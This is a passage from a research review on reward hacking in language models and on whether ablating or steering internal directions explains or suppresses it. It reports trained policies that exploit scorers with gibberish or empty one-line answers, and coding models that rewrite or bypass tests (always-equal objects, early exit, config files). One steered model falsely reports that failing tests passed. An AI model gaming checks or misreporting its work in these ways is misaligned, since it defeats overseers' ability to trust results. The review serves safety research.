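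Shinoda and colleagues found most of the correlated neurons in the early layers and suggest that the models capture these surface features through shallow processing. The location of these neurons shows where the features are easiest to detect. The weak effect in FsfairX suggests that the neurons most correlated with length carried little of length's influence on the score, although they also held far fewer neurons constant in that model.

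### Which biases behaved like one direction

Fein and colleagues divided the biases they studied into simple ones (length, hedging and position) and complex ones (sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models). They supported the division by comparing classifiers trained before and after removing a direction with one round of INLP. If a property occupies one direction, the first classifier should score near 1 and the second near 0.5.

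Hedging fitted this pattern well, with second scores between 0.516 and 0.561. For length, the second score was 0.509 in AllenAI's model but 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model, which Fein and colleagues treat as an exception where several directions represent length. Yet removing a single direction reduced that model's penalty on padded answers from 11.8 to 3.0 points, about as well as in the larger Skywork-Qwen model. A classifier could still detect the remaining information about length, but the reward score apparently made little use of it.

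The results for position bias show the opposite mismatch. In Skywork-Llama, one projection lowered the classifier's score from 0.642 to 0.516, but removing the position directions left the variation in accuracy between positions unchanged. The average shift that the researchers removed was therefore not what made the scorer favour some positions. INLP cannot support a claim about the bias without rescoring.

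The same problem affects the conclusion about writing style. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a given language model, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37 for individual pairings. Second classifiers mostly scored around 0.53, about the same as for hedging. Fein and colleagues still class this bias as complex, partly because the first classifiers were less accurate. They report no scores after removing a style direction, so it remains untested whether removing a single direction could reduce the bias.

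The evidence for a one-direction bias in these models is therefore strongest for hedging. Removing the hedging direction brought the penalty close to zero in all five scorers and left a preference that depended on whether the scorer knew the answer. The evidence is next strongest for padding, with a strong result in DeBERTa that carried over to other subjects and partial results in the newer models. Stated confidence was mixed up with useful information in the two best-calibrated models, and removing the position direction had a clear effect only in DeBERTa. Agreement with the user did not behave like a removable direction, because deserved and undeserved agreement were too alike. For the legal hacks, Liu and colleagues gave each fault its own direction and did not test a single shared one for comparison, so their gains could come from several separate biases, each with one direction.

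## Exploits found by search or training

Padding, hedging and the legal faults began with a researcher's guess, but a search or a training run starts without one. It tries many outputs and keeps whatever raises the score. The resulting exploit may therefore combine dozens of features that each raise the score slightly, and it may be very different from any text in the scorer's training data.

Both properties make ablation harder to interpret. An exploit built from many features may have no direction of its own, or its direction may mix those features in proportions specific to one training run. The exploit may also have no matched clean input. A padded answer can be paired with a short answer that has the same content, but a string with no content has no obvious match, so a difference of means will include everything that separates the string from ordinary text.

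### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to get high scores from a reward model, without the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, built on Llama, that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The trained models produced repeated fragments of several languages and computer code that did not answer the questions. On 100 questions, they compared eight outputs per question with an answer from GPT-5, in two versions of the experiment, and then did the same with a Skywork model built on Qwen.

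| Input | Llama-based scorer: mean score | Beat the GPT-5 answer | Qwen-based scorer: mean score | Beat the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained gibberish, version 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, version 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The scorer does not give high scores to everything unlike its training data. The random strings were as meaningless as the trained gibberish but scored far lower. Before training, the policy in version 2 averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based scorer, and about one in a hundred of its outputs beat the GPT-5 answer, so the high scores came from the training.

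These controls do not identify what the scorer responds to. The trained outputs are much more repetitive than uniformly random strings, so repetition or some other simple property of the trained outputs could still account for part of the score. Scoring random strings with the same amount of repetition, or trained outputs with their fragments shuffled, would have tested this.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the version 1 outputs short and rescored them. At every shortened length, up to 1,792 tokens (word fragments), the outputs scored lower on average than the GPT-5 answers. Including the last 256 tokens raised the mean from about +7 to above +30. A fixed bonus per token would have raised the score steadily, so this exploit is unlike padding. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to length, but cutting an output short also removes its ending, so their test cannot show which of the two caused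 it.

The direction a researcher would ablate here would depend heavily on the choice of clean group. Subtracting the average embedding of the GPT-5 answers from that of the high-scoring gibberish would give a direction that mostly separates gibberish from language. Subtracting the average embedding of random strings instead would come closer to isolating what the scorer rewards, since both groups are gibberish and only one scores well.

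### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its end. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a Skywork scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. With a Qwen scorer of 7 billion parameters, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen scorer checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no wrong step.

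The Skywork policy wrote elaborate wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57 per cent to content, but since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, much of that remainder was probably undeserved too. It may have come from features that survive rephrasing, such as the layout of the argument.

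Rephrasing changes the text roughly as ablation changes the embedding, and in both tests the two groups being compared must undergo the same edit. Tiwari and colleagues do not report scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, but this probably matters little, because rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average.

Stylistic changes that the researchers wrote themselves (rephrasing, more words, fewer words, reordering) had an average effect of 0.04 or less on either scorer, and they concluded that these scorers had largely overcome the style biases of older reward models. Training then produced a policy that got a large part of its gain from style. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a scorer can pass a test on hand-written exploits and still reward the same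 kind of feature in a form the researchers didn't think to write.

Which scorer looked weak also depended on the method used to find exploits. Tiwari and colleagues searched for short strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tested them on eight new flawed solutions. The best strings raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 for the small Skywork scorer, but only from 0.320 to 0.389 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The longest strings lowered the Qwen scorer's average. Yet reinforcement learning defeated the Qwen scorer fastest and most completely. That scorer rates a solution by its worst step, so extra text cannot make up for an error, but a policy can avoid errors by doing no mathematics.

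### The nearest work to an ablation

Neither these two studies nor the other 2026 studies of searched or trained exploits discussed below remove a direction from a scorer's embedding, so the evidence that ablation can explain such exploits is indirect.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that some added words pull the embedding of any text towards the average embedding, and that subtracting the average and rescaling to length 1 largely undid the effect. Subtracting the average shifts every embedding equally rather than projecting out a direction, so without rescaling it would not change the gaps between scores from a linear head. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, projected out the average direction in 38 embedding models and then rescaled. Classification improved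 clearly in 29 models and got clearly worse in none. In a smaller comparison of five models, removing a random direction changed performance by at most 0.03 percentage points. Ren and colleagues tested performance on ordinary tasks, not exploits.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Logan Riggs, 2024) is an older study that removed features from a scorer and measured how much of an undeserved score difference disappeared. The scorer was a preference model (another name for a reward model) built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Jannik Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six of the preference model's layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Riggs estimated which features moved the reward most, removed the top candidates one at a time to check, and then wrote prompts by hand to exploit them.

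Some of these features were crude. The model penalised web addresses and repeated text, and it rewarded "Thank you. No problem!" around an answer to a factual question. It also gave a higher reward to an assistant that simply conceded that the user was right. Removing the corresponding feature moved the reward in the expected direction each time, but it usually closed only part of the difference:

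- For repeated text, removing two features together mostly evened out some of the answers. Averaged over several questions and wordings, a difference remained even after Riggs removed the next few features as well.
- For web addresses, removing the five strongest features still left a difference.
- For the thank-you phrases, removing four features lowered the reward a great deal but brought it down to the level of the plain answer in only two of the versions tested.
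- For conceding to the user, removing three features was again not enough.

The partial result is informative because Riggs edited layers inside the network, where no algebra guarantees that a gap will close. The result may be partial because the model seems to have spread one preference over many features, since the web-address features pointed in similar directions. It may also be partial because the compared texts differed in unintended ways, such as punctuation, which the model rewarded too. A commenter on the post proposed that the handwritten prompts showed only how the model behaves on unusual input, and that it might judge ordinary answers more sensibly. Riggs thought this was most likely true of the thank-you case, because the assistant in the training data had probably never used the phrase that way. Riggs also considered the preference model a poor one, so current scorers may not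 have such crude features.

### Cases in which the direction misleads

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to exploit a reward model while a second network, the auditor, learned to recognise exploits from the reward model's embeddings. For each question, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's and scaled the result to length 1. Good answers tend to differ from the rejected answer along this direction, while high-scoring exploits tend to differ from the rejected answer in other ways, so poor alignment with the direction is a clue to hacking.

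Beigi and colleagues had used the clue to choose the auditor's training examples, and they worried that the auditor had only learned to measure alignment. So they built a test set that reversed the usual pattern, with genuine answers that aligned poorly and verified exploits that aligned well. The figures below are the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, averaged over sycophancy, length and cheating on coding tests. Guessing would score 0.5.

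| Detector | Ordinary cases | Reversed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the direction only | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, training exploits chosen by poor alignment | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor, training exploits chosen by excess reward | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full auditor, both criteria | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On the reversed cases, alignment alone did worse than guessing, while the full auditor's performance dropped only slightly. The direction correlated with genuine quality in ordinary data but did not make an answer genuine. Beigi and colleagues tested detection and removed nothing from the reward model, but their design would transfer well to ablation. A researcher could collect exploits whose coordinate on v is no higher than that of the clean inputs. If the two groups have the same average coordinate, ablating v cannot change the gap between their average scores under a linear head. If such exploits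 exist and still score too high, the scorer can be exploited without that direction.

### The policy's part in choosing the exploit

A scorer may have many weaknesses, but a policy can learn to exploit only those it happens to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies language models that judge whether a mathematics answer is correct. Some of these judges accept degenerate answers, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be right. For each of 14 kinds of degenerate answer, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted it and how often the policy produced it before reinforcement learning, then multiplied the two rates to get a score they call exposure.

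With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 3 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about 256 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 4.6 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern before the second, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

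Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation. The first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, the one the judge accepted most often in 6, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In three runs against one judge, which differed only in the random seed and in how often the policy initially produced each pattern, the pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first only once. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule blocking the original winning pattern, another pattern was exploited instead, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later in runs of 300 steps.

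These results come from one small policy, which gave degenerate answers so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to give more before any run went wrong. The judges also return a verdict, whereas a reward model computes a score from an embedding. Still, a direction fitted to one policy's exploits will probably reflect that policy's tendencies as well as the scorer's weaknesses. Researchers can also look for directions inside the policy.

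### What a convincing ablation would need

A researcher who fits a direction to exploits from policies trained against a reward model should fit it on exploits from some training runs and test it on exploits from others, with different seeds and preferably different starting policies. Exploits from the same run are not independent. The policy trained on the Qwen scorer wrote one sentence over and over, and in the runs by Lyu and colleagues one pattern usually crowded out the others. If the researcher split one run's exploits at random, the test exploits would be near copies of the fitting ones, and the test would prove very little.

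Testing one direction across different kinds of exploit would be harder still. Beigi and colleagues' auditors, which are nonlinear classifiers, scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse. Transfer to or from cheating on coding tests gave only 0.55 to 0.62. A single direction for hacking in general would have to transfer better than these classifiers did.

Closing the gap on other runs would show that those exploits depended on the direction. To claim that the direction is why the scorer can be exploited, the researcher would also have to run a new search for exploits against the ablated scorer. There is reason to expect that this search would find some. If an optimiser could move an embedding a fixed distance in any direction, its best move against a linear head would be along w, and the gain would be proportional to the length of w. At a cosine of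 0.24 between w and v, the average in *HARVE*, the ablated head is almost as long as the original, so the optimiser would still get 97 per cent of the original gain. Real text cannot reach every embedding, so the true figure could be quite different, and only a new search would measure it.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show why the new search has to be broad and long. Training a reward model to resist one kind of automated word swap cut the share of bad answers that this attack could lift above good ones from 95.3 to 68.3 per cent. A different kind of word swap still succeeded on 97.0 per cent, down from 99.3. They allowed up to 512 rounds of edits per answer, and found that fewer rounds made their models look more robust than they were. Partial protection still had some value. A language model trained on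 a reward model hardened in several ways won about 46 per cent of comparisons with one trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 39 to 43 per cent, with the rest tied.

The researcher should run equally long searches against the original scorer and against one with a placebo direction removed, as controls for the search against the ablated scorer. The comparison should cover the quality of the outputs as well as their scores, because ablation changes the scale of the scores. The training runs in *BIASREDUCER* did part of this, but they were short.

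## Experiments on language models that have learned to hack their reward

The experiments described so far edit a scorer and rescore a fixed set of inputs. Researchers have also edited the language model that writes the exploit. They find a direction in its internal states, remove it, let the model attempt new tasks and count how often it still hacks. In most of these experiments the reward comes from running tests on the model's code. A test suite has no embedding, so researchers have to look for a direction inside the model that writes the code.

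These experiments measure the hack rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gets past the check without doing the task. Many nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the hack, so the effect on this rate can't be worked out in advance with algebra, and a fall in the rate is a finding about the model. But hacking takes some skill, since the model has to find the weakness and exploit it without breaking its own code. An edit that damages the model's general abilities can therefore lower the hack rate too, so the researcher also needs to measure how often the edited model solves ordinary tasks.

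A language model holds one vector for each token. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some of the studies below ablate a direction from the residual stream after a chosen layer. Many instead steer the model, which means adding the same multiple of v to every token's vector. Subtracting a large multiple pushes the component along v past zero, so it can change behaviour more than ablation would.

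### Why later layers may rebuild what was removed

Ablation sets the component along v to zero, but each later layer adds its own output, which can also have a component along v. The later layers may recompute the property from other directions that still encode it, as BERT's later layers did with part of speech. Attention can also bring in the information from other positions in the text.

If removing a single direction changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a model that runs its text through the same layers several times. Removing the direction for one concept during the second loop left all 42 tested answers intact, but removing ten directions there left only 6 intact. According to the paper, the next loop can reconstruct one missing direction but not ten.

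Behaviour can also persist after an ablation without any rebuilding. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models judging factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Many later units pushed the verdict the other way in proportion to the signal from those neurons, even in the unedited model. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Suppose a direction adds 10 points to an output and later units respond by subtracting 4. Removing the direction then lowers the output by only 6, because the later units stop subtracting, though it looks as if the model repaired 4 points of damage.

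Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in five of seven families of language models. Each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. They suggest this is why steering often needs very large strengths. Editing several layers at once avoids some of these problems, but it also disturbs the model more.

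### A direction that predicts hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models on programming problems. They gave the models write access to the function that tested their code, but never told them to use it. From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they wrote checks that their own code failed. They then tried to solve the problems instead for about 15 training steps, solved few of them, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed.

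To look for a direction behind this, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about code. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and the other describes a worker who fixes the underlying problem. The difference of means over 60 such pairs gave a shortcut direction. The coordinate along this direction separated hacked from honest attempts with an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

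This is a strong result because a direction fitted to sentences about support tickets cannot simply encode what a rewritten test looks like. However, it shows only that the direction is predictive, not that the hacked score depends on it.

Wu and Tang tested removal only during training. They projected out any positive component along the shortcut direction, in layers about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the models generated their training attempts. They compared this with two penalties on the reward, one from a language model judge and one based on the shortcut coordinate.

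| Intervention during training | Hack rate, Phi-4-mini (%) | Hack rate, Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 78.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction | 72.3 | 53.4 |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Penalty for a high shortcut coordinate | 24.9 | 15.1 |

Wu and Tang removed a direction that predicted hacking almost perfectly, but this prevented only about 30 per cent of the hacking. Even that effect may not be specific to the direction, because they did not also remove a control direction, such as verbosity. The same direction worked much better as a detector, when it was used to reduce the model's reward for a high coordinate.

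Wu and Tang suggest that the effect was weak because the model could learn to route around the blocked direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* explains how this could happen. If training continues with a projection in place, the updates push parts of the network to write the missing information into directions that the output still uses. Wu and Tang do not report testing whether their models did this. A model with frozen weights could not adapt this way, so their experiment provides little evidence about what removing the direction from a finished model would do.

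### Removing directions from a trained hacker

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran that experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems, rewarding it only for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test failed, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. A full set of tests, not used in the reward, measured real success. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of attempts were hacks, and the pass rate on the full tests had fallen from a peak of 49 per cent to 12 per cent.

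Beigi and colleagues proposed that the model had acquired three abilities before it began to hack regularly: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference. To find a direction for each ability, they showed the model fixed solutions and asked it about them. Judge models scored its answers from 0 to 5. Each direction was the average internal state before high-scoring answers minus the average before low-scoring ones. They edited one layer for each ability.

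Removing all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, shuffled-label directions or a direction for success at coding lowered it by less. Adding the three directions raised the hack rate. Because nonlinear layers come after the edit, the results from removing and adding the directions support each other.

Coding accuracy without the tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing the coding-success direction cut it to 0.44. But the edit made ordinary failures more common instead of turning hacks into correct solutions, and the model produced fewer solutions that passed the flawed tests without hacking but passed only some of the full tests. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions are involved in how the model responds to being tested, and do not present the edit as a clean remedy. The controls make this result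 more convincing than Wu and Tang's, but most of the hacking remained. If the rate before the edit was near 65 per cent, removing three directions prevented about two-fifths of it.

The study also shows that a model with these abilities won't necessarily hack. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the full tests, the hack rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 training steps. But when questioned directly, the model still showed all three abilities on about 73 per cent of a fixed set of hacked solutions, almost the same as before. When they brought the flawed tests back, regular hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

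### One layer or several

ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, used 103 of these tasks to extract a cheating direction in a coding model and subtract it.

| Steering | Cheating rate (%) | Legitimate solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
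| None | 7.8 | 23.3 |
| While the model read the prompt | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| While it read the prompt and wrote its answer | 1.0 | 13.5 |

On 103 tasks, these percentages amount to about 8, 4 and 1 cheats, while legitimate solutions fell from 24 to 13 or 14. The edit eliminated more legitimate solutions than cheats. The thesis also reports that the cheating direction was spread across layers and that effective suppression required editing several layers at once. We would expect this if later layers can rebuild the signal, but also if many layers write it independently.

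Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, got a much better result from a single layer. They studied Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, using a direction that pointed from passages in which the model explicitly declined to hack to passages in which it hacked. They either subtracted a fixed amount of this direction or capped it, which means lowering the vector's coordinate along the direction to a threshold only when it exceeds that threshold. They ran 30 impossible tasks twice under each condition, and also ran the solvable originals to check the model's ability.

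| Edit at layer 35 | Hack rate (%) | Honest submissions (%) | Solve rate on original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Subtract 4 | 2 | 88 | 70 |

The cap at 0 is the closest of these to an ablation, since it removes any positive component along the direction. It prevented more than half of the hacking. Preventing nearly all of it required pushing the coordinate well below zero, towards the passages where the model declined. Subtracting the same direction also cut hacking from 42 to 28 per cent on questions unrelated to code, after the researchers chose a new strength for those questions.

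These results show that suppression does not always require steering at several layers or greatly reduce the model's ability. The two studies used different models and different contrasts, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in their results. Meek and colleagues also point out that declining to hack usually comes just before the model submits its work, so steering away from hacking partly means steering towards finishing. They report no results for a random or placebo direction, so we can't tell how much of the effect another push towards finishing would have produced. A written instruction not to hack did about as well, with a hack rate of 2 per cent, but one sentence from the user telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of the instruction's effect.

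### Steering towards and away from cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum study from June 2026, found that one direction could raise or lower cheating in Gemma-2-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters, while other directions that predicted cheating could not reduce it. In the prompt, the model was told that it had failed a coding task seven times and would be shut down if it failed again, and it was offered a forbidden way to pass, such as setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified. The findings call for some caution because the forum, LessWrong, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models.

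The author computed an authorisation direction from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. Moving the steering strength from −0.10 to +0.10 raised the cheating rate by 14 to 52 percentage points in seven of nine conditions. In the condition with the largest change, the model cheated in 20 per cent of runs at −0.10, 65 per cent without steering and 72 per cent at +0.10.

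The author also trained classifiers to recognise cheating from the model's internal states while it answered, and subtracted their directions at one layer. Subtracting the direction meant to capture commitment to the cheat changed the cheating rate, averaged over three conditions, by 0 points according to one judge model and −9 according to another. The judges' estimates differed widely, at 80 and 33 per cent for the same unsteered condition. The author accepts that the experiment could have missed an effect of about 20 points in any one condition.

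The post concludes that adding directions works and subtracting them does not. Its own data contradict this, because steering at −0.10 is a subtraction, and it lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in the seven conditions that responded. The two sets of directions also came from different sources, one from contrasting stories and the other from classifiers, and the author applied them at different layers. The classifier directions may have been good for detecting cheating but poor for changing it.

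The study and the thesis also differ on when a model commits to cheating. In the thesis, steering the model while it read the prompt was enough to suppress cheating, which the thesis presents as evidence that the commitment mostly forms at that stage. In Gemma, classifiers that read the model's state at the end of the prompt did no better than guessing on conditions missing from their training data. The models and tasks differ, so both could be right.

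Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran a broader set of controls. They fitted a direction to stories, none involving hacking, about everyday tasks such as tuning a piano that were going badly or well. They then subtracted it at one layer of Qwen3.6-27B while the model worked on an ImpossibleBench task that it almost always hacked. They subtracted the other directions below with the same strength, a quarter of the typical length of the internal vector.

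| Direction subtracted | Hack rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Random | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83 |
| The task is impossible | 80 |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77 |
| Desperation | 64 |
| The task is going badly | 39 |

On a second task, adding the "going badly" direction raised the hack rate from 41 to 87 per cent. This effect is clearly larger than any control's, but subtracting a nostalgia direction, which has no obvious connection with cheating, also lowered the rate by 14 points, compared with 58 for the "going badly" direction. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise along this direction before a hack, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that the direction explains only part of the hacking that happens without steering.

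Doubling the strength removed all hacking, but for a bad reason, since in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. A check on ordinary ability did not catch this because the model still solved the possible version of the task in all 20 runs. In that version, it was correct to believe that the test had passed.

The controls led to a different conclusion in GPT-OSS-20B, another model in the study. Subtracting the "going badly" direction cut hacking on a different set of coding tasks from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent. Subtracting one random direction had no effect, but subtracting another cut hacking to 1 run in 146. The second random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and raised its honest solve rate to 60 per cent, apparently by making it reason for longer before acting. Under the rule the researchers had set in advance, the reduction from the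 "going badly" direction did not count as specific to that direction, though it would have looked specific if the first random direction had been the only control.

### A placebo that worked as well as the real direction

In July 2026 an independent researcher found a direction that came even closer to matching a hacking direction, this time when the directions were used to guide training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, can overwrite the tests that grade it. The researcher adapted an environment of this kind to try gradient routing, which gives the model two small sets of extra weights. When a training attempt looks like a hack, training updates only one set, called the quarantine. Deleting the quarantine after training should then remove the model's tendency to hack.

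Gradient routing normally needs labels that identify some of the hacks. The researcher instead computed a direction from about 20 pairs of hacked and honest solutions and used it to decide which attempts to send to the quarantine. As a placebo, the researcher used a direction computed from a contrast between vampires and werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deleting the quarantine |
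|---|---|
| Hacked versus honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

Without the vampire comparison, this would look like a success. The relevant direction eliminated hacking, a random direction only reduced it, and a model trained without routing hacked about a third of the time. The evaluation used 32 prompts, so a hack rate of 0.094 is 3 hacks, and the difference between the random direction and the other two is small. The random direction was also at a disadvantage because it lay outside the part of the space where the extra weights operated, while both fitted directions lay inside it.

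The author attributes this to a flaw in the training data. To save time, the author had added about four ready-made hacks, but no ready-made honest solutions, to each batch of 32 attempts for the first 30 steps. The added hacks came from another source and differed from the model's own attempts in many ways. A direction could therefore sort the attempts by separating the added text from the model's own text, without representing hacking, and almost any meaningful contrast was good enough for that.

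The author then repeated the training without the added hacks and tested how well each direction identified the hacks among the model's own attempts. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with extra weight given to avoiding false alarms. Directions from hacked and honest pairs scored between 0.19 and 0.45, depending on how the author had written the pairs and where in the network he or she measured. The vampire direction scored between 0.20 and 0.37, and in one of the four places it scored 0.37 while the direction from handwritten coding pairs scored 0.19. A direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69. The author concluded that directions of this kind were not precise enough to route training in a realistic setting.

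## Studies of the method: unintended changes and rival directions

The vampire direction suppressed hacking as effectively as the real one, so an edit can succeed for reasons unrelated to the property the researcher has in mind. Research on the method helps explain why. The edit may change more than the researcher intends. Even if it doesn't, the direction may be one of many that would have given the same result.

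### What else the removal destroys

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection as ways of removing a grammatical property from BERT's embeddings. Mean projection extends the difference of means to properties with many values. For each value, it removes the direction that points from the average of the embeddings without that value to the average of those with it.

INLP, mean projection and LEACE all hid the property about equally well. A newly trained linear classifier did at most 4 points better than always guessing the most common label. The methods differed greatly in how much else they changed. To hide a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence, INLP removed 779 directions and mean projection removed 41. The average cosine similarity between an embedding before and after the edit was 0.31 for INLP, 0.80 or more for mean projection and 0.89 or more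 for LEACE.

The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1 per cent before any edit.

| Property removed | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP removed | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Mean projection and LEACE remove far fewer directions than INLP, and removing the same number of random directions barely lowered accuracy. Removing as many random directions as INLP does lowered accuracy more than INLP itself on two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot show whether BERT uses those properties, because after several rounds its classifiers have little left to learn and their directions become increasingly random.

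The random control was harsher than it looks, though. A BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, and removing them leaves nothing. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them eliminates fewer dimensions. In a version of the experiment that hid the words BERT had to predict, removing 738 INLP directions lowered the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425. A fair control would remove as many dimensions as INLP did, rather than as many directions.

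Restoring the removed property gives better evidence against INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the edited models the correct grammatical relations as extra input, accuracy returned to 96.8 per cent after mean projection and 96.6 after LEACE, but only 87.1 after INLP. The extra labels inflate these figures, as they did in the original experiment, but INLP's shortfall still shows that it also destroyed other information.

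Repeated runs of INLP can also support opposite conclusions. For fine-grained part of speech, Elazar and colleagues measured 12.3 per cent accuracy after INLP and 56.5 per cent after removing random directions, which suggested that BERT relied on the property. In the replication, INLP needed more rounds, and removing random directions lowered accuracy more than INLP did. The number of rounds depends partly on random starting values.

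Removing a single direction is a much smaller edit than any of these, but it raises a milder form of the same concern. Mean projection and LEACE hid the properties equally well from linear classifiers, but mean projection lowered word prediction more every time. Some of the extra damage probably came from removing information unnecessarily. A researcher who finds that an ablation lowers a score could repeat it with LEACE and see how much of the effect remains.

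### Embeddings the scorer never meets

Setting an embedding's coordinate along a direction to zero can produce an embedding unlike any that real inputs produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports an extreme case in which this edit made a recurrent language model write strings of digits and word fragments. When the researchers instead set the coordinate to its average over examples without the behaviour, the model wrote coherent text.

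When a nonlinear layer follows the edit, the choice of target value can also change the conclusion about a score gap. Suppose the score is a + b − 30, with negative results set to zero, where a is the coordinate along v and b is another coordinate. Clean answers have a = 45 and b = 5, and hacked answers have a = 55 and b = 8.

| Edit | Clean score | Hacked score | Gap | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
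| None | 20 | 33 | 13 | |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Set a to the clean average, 45 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 77% |

Of the 13 points of advantage, 3 came from b. The first edit removed these as well, but only because it pushed every input below the point where the scorer responds at all, so the whole advantage appeared to run through a. An edit that removes the entire advantage can therefore be a sign that the scorer has stopped working.

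The researcher can catch this by repeating the ablation with the clean average as the target and by measuring how far zero is from ordinary inputs. If clean answers average 45 on v with a standard deviation of 5, zero is nine standard deviations from the average, and the scorer's output there is weak evidence of how it scores real text.

### Raising the strength until something happens

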